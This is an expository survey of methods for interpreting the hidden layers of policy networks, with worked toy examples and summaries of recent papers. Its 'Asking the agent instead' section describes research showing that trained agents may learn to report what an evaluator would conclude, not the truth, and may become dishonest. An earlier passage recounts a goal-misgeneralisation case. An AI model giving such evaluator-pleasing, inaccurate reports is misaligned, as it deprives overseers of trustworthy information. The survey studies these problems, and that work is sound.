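# Interpreting the Hidden Layers of Neural-Network Policies: Dimension, Consistency Across Environments, and Limits

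## Policy networks and the reasons for studying their hidden layers

A policy network is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions. It takes an observation, such as a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints, and outputs an action or a probability for each available action. The hidden layers between input and output each compute a list of numbers whose meaning no programmer specified. Researchers record these numbers to learn what the network distinguishes in its surroundings. Some go further and call them the agent's internal model, meaning a representation of the surroundings that the network computes and that its actions depend on.

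Many policy networks are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or a real room, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to maximize the total reward over time. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from that point onward. Other policy networks learn by imitation, from recordings of what an expert did. Every training run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same training procedure produces a different network when the seed changes. Each run also has a training distribution, which is the range of situations the policy met in training and how often each occurred.

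### One observation, start to finish

*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) writes a policy as $\pi(o) = \psi(\phi(o))$. The encoder $\phi$ runs from the input up to a chosen hidden layer and turns the observation $o$ into an activation vector $x$, with one number for each unit of that layer. The controller $\psi$, the rest of the network, turns $x$ into an action. The layer's latent space is the set of all activation vectors it can produce.

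Take a cart that should stay near the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. It observes its distance $L$ to the left wall, its distance $R$ to the right wall, and the brightness $B$ of a flickering lamp. The hidden layer has three units:

$$x_1 = \max(0, R-L), \quad x_2 = \max(0, L-R), \quad x_3 = \max(0, B).$$

The controller uses $x_1$ as the score for moving right and $x_2$ as the score for moving left, and gives $x_3$ a weight of zero. It converts the scores into a probability, $P(\text{right}) = e^{x_1}/(e^{x_1}+e^{x_2})$. If $L=1$, $R=3$ and $B=5$, the activation vector is (2, 0, 5) and the probability of moving right is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. Suppose the cart does move right, by half a metre, and goes on drawing its actions in this way (at step 3 the even odds happen to come out as "right"). Four steps leave this record:

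| Step | Observation (L, R, B) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 3.0, 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2.5, 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.0, 2.0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.5, 1.5, 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.27 |

An analyst of hidden layers works on the three middle columns, with one row per step and one column per unit. Real tables have the same layout but are bigger. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, recorded a 64-unit layer of a robot gripper's policy over three episodes of 40 actions, or about 120 rows. They kept only episodes in which the gripper picked up its object, to get a wide range of rewards, so their table contains no data on what the layer does when the policy fails.

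Most of this literature uses two tools to read such a table. The first is principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts each column's mean and finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In the cart's table, the leading direction lies almost exactly along unit 3 and accounts for about 89 percent of the variance. Unit 3 has no effect on the controller's output, so a direction can account for most of the variance without mattering to the policy.

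A linear probe predicts a chosen quantity from an activation vector $x$ using a linear model, $p(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The analyst fits $w$ and $b$ on rows for which the quantity's true value is known. For the lamp's brightness, $w=(0,0,1)$ and $b=0$ give a perfect probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains that probes are kept this simple because a rich enough probe can succeed through its own capacity to learn, whatever the activations contain.

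### What a row means in different kinds of policy

The cart has a feedforward policy, so each row depends only on the current observation. Designers often include a little history in an observation, though. Ricciardi and colleagues, for example, give their agents four consecutive video frames at once so that speed is visible.

That trick fails when the agent needs to remember something from long ago. An image of a door could come from many places in a building, and each place may call for a different action. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this perceptual aliasing. To handle it, a recurrent policy carries an internal state $z$, which it updates at each step from the old state, the last action and the new observation. Two rows with the same observation can then differ, and the order of the rows matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces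 the study of such states back to Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

Many reinforcement-learning agents have both an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates value and guides the actor's training. The two often share an encoder. If a probe can read value from the shared layer, the obvious explanation is that the critic needs it there, so we learn little about how the agent acts. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared shared and separate encoders on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the separate critic's encoder carried 35 percent more information than the shared one about which training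 level the agent was in, and the separate actor's carried 20 percent less.

The actor's encoder also carried 37 percent more information about value, even though it no longer had to estimate value. Garcin and colleagues traced this increase to the data. During training, the critic had led the agent to observations that contained more information about value, and the actor's encoder extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. A quantity can evidently become more prominent in a hidden layer because the agent has started to visit different places.

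Vision-language-action (VLA) policies are the largest policies in this family. Developers make them by further training a pretrained image-and-text model to produce robot movements. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, π0.5, which takes an image, the robot's joint and position readings, and an instruction in words, and outputs a chunk of several actions. The policy processes a sequence of tokens (small pieces of image or text), and every layer computes one vector per token. To get a single row per step, Bhardwaj and colleagues average the vectors over the tokens, which loses the differences between parts of the image.

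Many VLAs also have a separate action decoder, which can range from a simple linear map to a complex diffusion model, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). The phrase "the hidden layer of a VLA" is therefore incomplete unless the analyst also specifies the component, the layer and how tokens are handled. VLA output is also harder to interpret, because a language model's intermediate layers can be related to words, whereas a VLA produces motions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that these motions become meaningful only after many correct steps in a row.

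### Which layer to take

A network has no marked boundary between its encoder and its controller. Ricciardi and colleagues place it just after the convolutional layers (the image-processing part), where the network flattens its feature maps into one vector. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) uses the last hidden layer instead, and notes that most work on features in reinforcement learning does the same. One reason is convenience, since only a linear map separates that layer from the output. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) chose the layer for this reason, explaining that the map from earlier layers is nonlinear and the mathematics may become intractable.

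A theorem by Lee and Kondor gives a better reason to study hidden layers, at least for some networks. Suppose two networks have final activation vectors $\gamma(x)$ and $\gamma_*(x)$ of the same length $d$, and final weight matrices $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$. Suppose also that their output scores agree on every input, so that $\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x)$, that the vectors $\gamma(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions, and that both matrices have rank $d$. Then a single invertible linear map turns one network's activation vectors into the other's. This is because $\Lambda_*$ has a left inverse, and applying it to both sides expresses $\gamma_*$ as a fixed matrix times $\gamma$. The last hidden layer is therefore the same in both networks, up to a change of coordinates.

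But rank $d$ requires at least as many outputs as hidden units. Language models easily meet this condition because their vocabularies are huge, but policies with few actions usually don't. The gripper policy of McInroe and colleagues has 64 units and eight linear outputs (seven actions and a value estimate), so at least 56 directions of the layer can vary without changing any output. The cart's unit 3 is a smaller example of this. For such policies, the theorem does not guarantee that two networks with equal behaviour have matching last layers.

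The last layer is also very close to the action output and may encode little besides the action. In a network trained on ten Atari games at once, *Policy Distillation* (2015) attributed the spread of last-layer activations within each game to the statistics of the output. To guard against this, several recent studies record more than one layer. *S2A2* (2026), which compares robot policies of different designs, records one layer near the action output and one from the interior, and Bhardwaj and colleagues record every layer of the transformer. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Wulff, Lanza and colleagues found that representations in the action decoder of GR00T N1.5, another VLA, become more refined in the middle layers and settle toward the output.

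In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested whether early layers handle perception and late layers handle action in two such models. They translated each layer's weight vectors into the tokens those vectors favour. Tokens that stand for actions were most common in the final layer, but made up at least a few percent of the tokens in every layer. Dividing these models into an "encoder" and a "controller" therefore does not separate perception from action.

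### Why look inside at all

Watching an agent shows what it does but not how it computes its actions, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for networks of two linear layers, $y = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for every input but changes the hidden vectors to $QW_1x$. They even found a solution to a sorting task in which the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Solutions with the smallest possible weights have less freedom, because the pattern of similarities between inputs is fixed, which rules out the elephant. This result is a reason to study hidden layers but also to interpret them with caution, since a hidden layer's geometry may be unrelated to the task.

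Trained policies can also behave identically yet use their inputs differently. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks with different seeds to imitate one expert. The environment was partly random, so watching a few episodes could not establish that two networks behaved alike. They used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and the probability of every transition, and kept the policies for which the results were identical. Some of these still ranked the input features differently by their influence on the output. The rankings come from gradients with respect to the input, so they are indirect evidence about hidden layers. The differences still mattered in practice, because a combination of the policies could be more robust than a single one when the environment changed.

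Observed behaviour also covers few situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its training performance could not have shown which of the two goals it had learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests more widely, with agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but the number of possible environments is unlimited. Researchers hope that activations will reveal in advance which regularity a policy has picked up. Activations do not do so automatically, because as long as the coin lies at the end of every level, a probe for "where the coin is" and a probe for "where the level ends" will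 succeed or fail together.

A hidden layer of a feedforward policy cannot contain more information about the surroundings than the observation did, and it usually contains less. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed encoder that still allows perfect performance has two possible outputs, "accept" and "reject". It discards the part's shape, its place in line and the number of parts to come. A successful probe on a hidden layer is therefore more interesting than one on the raw image, which contains nearly everything, because it shows that the encoder kept information it could have discarded.

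Recording a policy's activations also adds little work, because the policy has to compute them anyway in order to act. Barez and colleagues contrast artificial networks with brains, whose internal states are much harder to observe and alter. Bhardwaj and colleagues use recorded activations to monitor a robot while it runs, and their probe is between 5 and 20,000 times faster than monitors built on a separate large model. This approach requires access to the network's internals, which the owners of commercial systems often withhold.

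### Present, used, or part of a model

Reports on hidden layers tend to confuse three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a quantity is *present*, meaning that one can work it out from the activation vector. A probe with proper controls can establish this. For example, the lamp's brightness is present in the cart's hidden layer.

Saying that the policy *uses* the quantity is a further claim, which means that its actions would change if the activations carried a different value. The controller does not use brightness, because it gives brightness no weight. It does use the difference between $R$ and $L$, since setting unit 1 to zero at step 1 lowers the probability of moving right from 0.88 to 0.50. Real policies show a milder form of this gap between presence and use. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that linear probes easily recover the instruction from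 a VLA's activations, yet the wording of the instruction affects behaviour less when the scene already makes the task plain. Häon and colleagues found concepts such as "slow" inside their VLAs, but did not count this as proof that the concepts influence the robot, and went on to alter the activations.

The strongest claim is that the quantity belongs to an *internal model* of the surroundings. In the 4-metre corridor, the probe $2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives the cart's distance to the left wall without error at every step, from units that the controller uses. But when the cart is 1 metre from the left wall of a 10-metre corridor, unit 1 outputs 8 and the probe gives a distance of −2 metres. The layer encodes the cart's offset from the middle, not its distance to the wall. The probe worked in the 4-metre corridor, the only one on record, because the two quantities always differ by 2 metres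 there.

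## What would make a hidden layer an internal model

The cart's layer encoded an offset that could be mistaken for a distance until the corridor got wider. To avoid such mistakes, anyone claiming that a layer contains a model of the surroundings has to specify the surroundings, the quantity and how to read that quantity from the layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that does this and that researchers can test on a trained network.

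### A map from activations to a simplified world

The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is the real living room, including the furniture, the dust and the robot itself. The observation function $\alpha$ represents a camera, which turns the state of the room, $w$, into an image $\alpha(w)$. The policy network turns this image into motor commands. Cutting the network at a hidden layer gives an encoder $\phi$ and a controller $\psi$, as before. The example also includes a simplified world $m(w)$, such as the robot's two coordinates on a floor plan.

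The layer contains a world model if some map $g$ satisfies

$$g(\phi(\alpha(w))) = m(w)$$

for every state $w$ of the room. There are two routes from the room to the floor plan, and they must agree. One measures the robot's position directly. The other takes the camera image, runs the encoder and applies $g$ to the activation vector.

Both $g$ and $m$ must come from classes of simple functions the analyst fixes in advance. Otherwise every layer would qualify, because the analyst could pick any $g$ and define $m$ as the result. The map $g$ must be simple for the same reason that probes must be, and if $g$ has to be linear, the test is a linear probe. For $m$, Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, but admit that this class is vague.

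Good behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hidden layer to be an internal model. A program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They also accept approximate equality, since few networks do anything exactly, so a model may explain only part of a network's behaviour. For example, the board state can be read from the activations of a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, but the network also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

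### Ruling out trivial models

The basic definition admits many uninteresting cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. The first is that the model be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function of the network's input gives the same reading. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has range sensors that report its distance from two walls at right angles. The input then already contains its coordinates, so we learn nothing about the encoder by finding them in a hidden layer. If the input is a camera image, a linear probe on the raw pixels will probably fail, and a successful probe on the hidden layer is then evidence that the encoder has learned to extract the coordinates.

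This comparison can be unfair when the input and the layer differ greatly in size, because the larger one gives a linear probe more weights to fit. Li and colleagues therefore suggest a second control, which is to replace the encoder with a random function and try to fit the probe again.

A model is *emergent* if it can't be computed as a simple function of the network's output. If the vacuum cleaner's network also has to output the vacuum's coordinates for a phone app, its last layers must contain those coordinates, so they are not emergent. Likewise, value in an encoder shared by an actor and a critic is not emergent, because the critic outputs value.

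A model is *causal* if the output depends on it. The robot's coordinates could be encoded in units that don't affect the controller's output, like the lamp's brightness in the cart. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete if it determines the whole output. In a weaker version, the model only has to determine some varying aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right, while the robot's speed depends on other things. Testing either version requires changing the activations and observing the behaviour.

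The word *local* limits the scope of a claim without adding a requirement. If $g$ gives the right coordinates in the living room but not in the kitchen, the network has a local model of the living room. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the best available for general-purpose systems.

The cart shows that a model can meet some of these conditions but not others. The model here is the cart's offset from the middle of the corridor, $(L-R)/2$, which equals $(x_2-x_1)/2$. It is causally complete, because the probability of moving right depends only on $x_1-x_2$. But it is not learned, because subtracting one input from the other gives it, and it is not emergent, because the difference between the two action scores also gives it. A policy can therefore depend entirely on a representation that its encoder did almost nothing to produce.

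If "internal model" means a representation that the network computes and that its actions depend on, the two conditions that matter are "learned" and "causal". Emergence seems less important for policies. A robot that reports its position and also uses that position to steer has a model of where it is, even if that model is unsurprising.

### What a window of observations already contains

The "learned" condition is harder to satisfy than it looks when a network receives past observations. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 1980 theorem by Floris Takens. Suppose $n$ numbers describe a system's state, the state changes by a fixed smooth rule, and an observer measures one number at each step. Then, apart from degenerate cases, a window of $2n+1$ consecutive measurements determines the whole state, and the set of all such windows is a smoothly distorted copy of the set of states.

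A swinging pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its speed, so $n=2$ and five successive measurements of one quantity are enough to reconstruct its state. A network trained to predict the next measurement might have a faithful copy of that state in its hidden layer. This would be less impressive than it looks, because storing the last five measurements would also produce a copy.

If a policy receives several video frames or has a memory, a probe on its hidden layer should be compared with a probe on the same window of observations, not on the latest observation alone. The window may encode the environment's state nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe fails on the window but succeeds on a layer that has made the encoding linear. By the linear standard, the policy would then have learned a model. But a more flexible probe might do just as well on the window, so whether a model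 counts as learned depends on the class of probes.

Takens's theorem also assumes that the system's state changes according to a fixed rule. An agent in a room meets this assumption only if the policy and the room are both deterministic and the state includes any memory the policy carries.

Li and colleagues ask only that the layer represent the current state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is stricter and requires an internal model of the hidden state, of how observations arise from it, and of how actions change it. A robot vacuum whose activations encode a perfect floor plan meets Li and colleagues' requirement, but it may have nothing that predicts where a left turn would take it. Probes for the current state cannot show whether it does.

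### How far a layer's coordinates are arbitrary

Many methods for studying activations measure the distance between activation vectors and count states with nearby vectors as similar for the network. These distances should not be taken at face value, because rescaling the weights can change them without changing the network's output. The cart's hidden units are ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For any positive $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0,z)$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by $c$ therefore multiplies its activation by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ keeps its contribution to the next layer the same.

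Take two such units with outgoing weights (1, 1), and multiply the first unit by 10. The outgoing weights become (0.1, 1).

| State | Activations before | Output before | Activations after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (10, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| C | (1, 2) | 3 | (10, 2) | 3 |

Before the change, C lies at distance 1 from B and 2 from A. Afterwards it is 10 from B and still 2 from A, so its nearest neighbour has changed from B to A. The leading principal component, which was mostly along unit 2, is now mostly along unit 1. Every output and action is the same as before. A linear probe is less affected, because it can give the same predictions by dividing its weight on unit 1 by 10.

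Only some changes of coordinates have this property. The table below lists the main ones, assuming that the outgoing weights change to compensate.

| Change to the hidden units | ReLU | tanh | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder them | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Multiply one by a positive number other than 1 | preserved | not preserved | preserved |
| Flip the sign of one | not preserved | preserved | preserved |
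| Rotate them by an arbitrary angle | not preserved | not preserved | preserved |

The linear column is the case Braun and colleagues studied, where any invertible matrix will do. A nonlinearity removes most of that freedom. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) explains that, for ReLU, a negative factor turns $\max(0,x)$ into $\min(0,x)$, so the output stays the same only if the unit's activation function changes as well.

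Rotation fails for a similar reason. Suppose the weighted sums in two ReLU units are (1, −1). The activations are (1, 0), and outgoing weights of (1, 1) give an output of 1. Rotating the incoming weights by a quarter turn changes the sums to (1, 1), and the opposite rotation, meant to cancel the first, changes the outgoing weights to (−1, 1). The activations are now (1, 1), so the output is 0. An analyst can rotate recorded activations without changing the policy, but the rotated numbers are no longer the outputs of ReLU units.

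Some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond reordering and positive scaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways in which these arise, and shows that they are absent for a set of weights of positive measure. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and more units than their function requires. Such a network can contain duplicate units that together contribute what one unit could, or units whose effects on the output cancel. The cart's lamp unit, whose outgoing weight is zero, is the simplest kind of surplus unit.

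Surplus units make a hidden layer's geometry flexible. Theiss and colleagues describe this geometry with a table of inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. They compare it with a target table, which could come from another network or from brain recordings. If the inputs are affinely independent, as a small set of large images usually is, a ReLU network can be rewritten to bring the correlation between the two tables arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any target, without changing the network's function. For 20 images, 189 units beyond the minimum are enough.

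One can recover a unique geometry by considering, among all versions of a network that compute the same function, only those with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example above, if the first unit's incoming weights (with its constant) have length 1, the unit adds 1 + 1 = 2 to this sum before rescaling and 100 + 0.01 afterwards, which rules out the second version. Theiss and colleagues prove that under certain conditions all the versions with the smallest sum share one table of inner products, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training towards these versions, but training may not reach them, and few studies of policies check whether it has.

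### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Rescaling leaves each unit's role unchanged, but two networks with the same outputs can also differ in how they divide up the computation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that training toward a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce representations with two faults. A representation is fractured if the network uses several disconnected pieces for one concept, each active in a different context. It is entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other.

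Kumar and colleagues experimented with small networks that each draw a single image. A network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Because the pixels are the only inputs, a picture can show the complete behaviour of each hidden unit. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks. The researchers rewrote this network in regular layers, then trained a second network of the same design from random weights to reproduce the skull. The two images are practically identical.

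The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while a single-weight change in the trained network distorts the picture.

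Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network might be as orderly as the evolved one along directions other than single units. They still found disorder along its principal components. When they moved the weights in random directions, the evolved skull again changed in more meaningful ways. This second test is more convincing because it does not depend on how anyone reads the units.

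The comparison still changes several things at once, since the evolved network had a different algorithm, no fixed target and people selecting at every generation. Kumar and colleagues present the work as a position paper and do not claim that every use of gradient descent has this result. In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) suggest that it need not. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and penalized the first network when the reconstruction was poor. The hidden units of image networks became more regular. On a small transformer learning division modulo 97, the fastest version reached 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps.

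Neither experiment involved an agent, so the hypothesis remains a conjecture about policies. If it holds, a policy might detect doors on its left and doors on its right through unrelated mechanisms, and a linear probe for "door ahead" could succeed by adding the two signals. A researcher could then mistake the two mechanisms for a single concept. If training had never linked them, further training on left-hand doors might not improve the handling of right-hand ones.

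### A proof that general agents contain world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove, without using activations, that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This definition is closer to the stricter one above than to that of Li and colleagues.

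The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. The agent sees the full state and chooses actions deterministically, based on its goal and history. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then at the next moment switch on the dishwasher", or several such sequences joined by "or". The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

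The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the vacuum cleaner gets over a doorsill with probability 0.7 at each attempt. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: by succeeding at most $r$ times in ten attempts, or by succeeding more than $r$ times. Each alternative starts with a different action, so the vacuum cleaner's first action shows which one it has chosen.

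With $r=6$, the second alternative has a probability of 0.65, and an optimal robot chooses it. With $r=7$, its probability drops to 0.38, and the robot switches to the first. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability of crossing the sill. The experimenter gets this estimate without observing any crossings, and can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

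Longer goals make the estimate finer. If $p$ is the true transition probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues bound the error by

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition probability of 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.07. The experiments used a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the error, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

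The theorem does not hold for goals that concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals but whose choices give no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not cover a policy trained for a single task, because there is no range of goals to query it with. This excludes the cart and many of the policies whose hidden layers researchers have studied.

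Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random some of the time, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. Cifuentes points out that the second extension is odd because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach a goal without any sign that it has done so. After the first action, the best strategy in the proof is to move at random, so only the first action shows what the agent knows. The result might no longer hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

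The theorem does not show that any particular layer contains the model. The procedure uses only the policy's outputs, combined across many different goals. A lookup table with the same outputs would therefore contain the same model in this sense, though it has no hidden layers. Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, since the activations determine its actions. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but it does not imply that the activation vector at one moment contains the transition probabilities, let alone that a linear probe could read them. They also state that their proof shows that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

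### Brooks's case against representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices and had no division into central and peripheral systems. Richens and colleagues summarize his position as the view that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a continuous loop of perception and action without explicit representations. A robot has little need to store the doorsill's position if it can look again at any moment.

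Richens and colleagues reply that there is no such shortcut to a general agent. Their argument counts against the broadest form of Brooks's thesis, which covers all intelligent behaviour. It does not apply to his robots, which did not have to accept arbitrary goals of many steps, and the result about next-step goals gives him some support. The two sides also mean different things by a model. Brooks objected to explicit representations as components of a design, while the theorem concerns information that an outsider could work out from the agent's choices. An agent could satisfy the theorem without having a layer that contains a readable map.

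A policy's competence is weak evidence that its hidden layers contain an internal model. A robot vacuum that covers the floor by bouncing off walls doesn't need a floor plan. One that can reach any named room by a new route after someone blocks the old one is more likely to have a floor plan, but researchers would still have to look for it in the hidden layers.

### Asking the agent instead

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of methods for training an agent to answer questions about its surroundings cannot guarantee honest answers. An honest answer is the one the agent itself considers most likely, and knowledge is "latent" when the people asking cannot observe the answer themselves. These methods are therefore not a guaranteed substitute for examining the agent's hidden layers.

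Suppose the vacuum cleaner has to report whether the floor is clean, and a person checks its answers against the camera image. During training, the image always shows the floor's true condition. A policy that reports its best estimate of that condition then gets full marks, and so does one that reports what the person would conclude from the image. Their answers differ after training, when dirt lies where the camera cannot show it. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

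The theorem assumes that feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that are optimal in the training situations. Under these assumptions, the method may produce the agent that simulates the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent will be dishonest.

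The assumption of indifference is the most open to question, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, such as those with small weights, and that preference might happen to favour honesty. The theorem rules out certainty that an agent will be honest, but does not establish how likely honesty is. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and a network's hidden layers give no reason to expect this.

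Feedback based on the agent's internals falls outside the theorem, and Friedl and colleagues leave it to future work. Such feedback would not automatically remove the ambiguity. A probe for "the floor is clean" needs labelled examples, and if the labels come from the same person looking at the same images, the probe may detect what that person would conclude rather than whether the floor is clean. To tell which it detects, the analyst needs some cases where the person is wrong and the truth is known by other means.

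## Maps and clusters of activations

Researchers often map a layer's activations before probing it, because a map, unlike a probe, does not require them to choose a quantity to look for. They run the policy, record an activation vector at every step, and use a projection algorithm to turn each vector into a point in two or three dimensions. They then colour the points by reward, estimated value or chosen action to see whether any of these varies in an orderly way across the map. Where points form a group, researchers check whether the corresponding observations have something in common. A clustering algorithm can also find the groups, using either the projected points or the original activation vectors.

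In the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) compare such maps to microscopes, because both can reveal things nobody was looking for. They recommend treating these findings as hypotheses and testing them by other means. Many studies of policies don't do this testing.

### What the projections preserve and distort

A map in two or three dimensions can't preserve all the distances in a layer with dozens of units, so each algorithm preserves some and distorts others. A PCA map plots the two or three leading components, which keep more of the variance than any other linear projection of the same dimension. Points that are close together in the layer stay close on the map, but points that differ only in the discarded directions overlap. The leading components also may not matter to the policy, as with the lamp's brightness in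 the cart example.

t-SNE, the most common nonlinear method, sacrifices long distances to preserve neighbours. From the distances $d_{ij}$ in the layer, it computes the probability that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is larger where points are sparse, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst sets this number, known as the perplexity. The algorithm defines probabilities for the points on the map in a similar way and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible. Distant pairs have probabilities near zero however far apart they are, so the distance between two groups on the map means little. UMAP, a newer method, is also designed to preserve neighbours.

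A clear gap between two groups on a map can be misleading too. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. Suppose states form two groups, with a distance of 1 between members of the same group and 3 between members of different groups. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109. This multiplies every exponential in the t-SNE formula by the same factor, which cancels. The map still shows two separate groups, although the distances are now 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score, a common measure of how well clusters are separated, falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Something similar can happen in a real layer if many units carry independent noise, because the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

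Bergam and colleagues also destroyed a two-cluster map by adding a single point at the mean of the data, and found that t-SNE often absorbs distant outliers into the nearest cluster. For a policy, those outliers might come from the rare situations in which it fails. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere, in which t-SNE separated the caps but lost the arrangement of points within each one.

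PaCMAP is designed to preserve both neighbours and overall layout. Like t-SNE, it pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but it also pulls together "mid-near" pairs. For each point, it finds a mid-near partner by sampling six other points at random and taking the second closest. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and showed that it kept both the toes and the overall shape of a three-dimensional mammoth skeleton. But in later tests on the five datasets in *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026), PaCMAP was not consistently better than t-SNE or UMAP at preserving which of two points is closer to a third.

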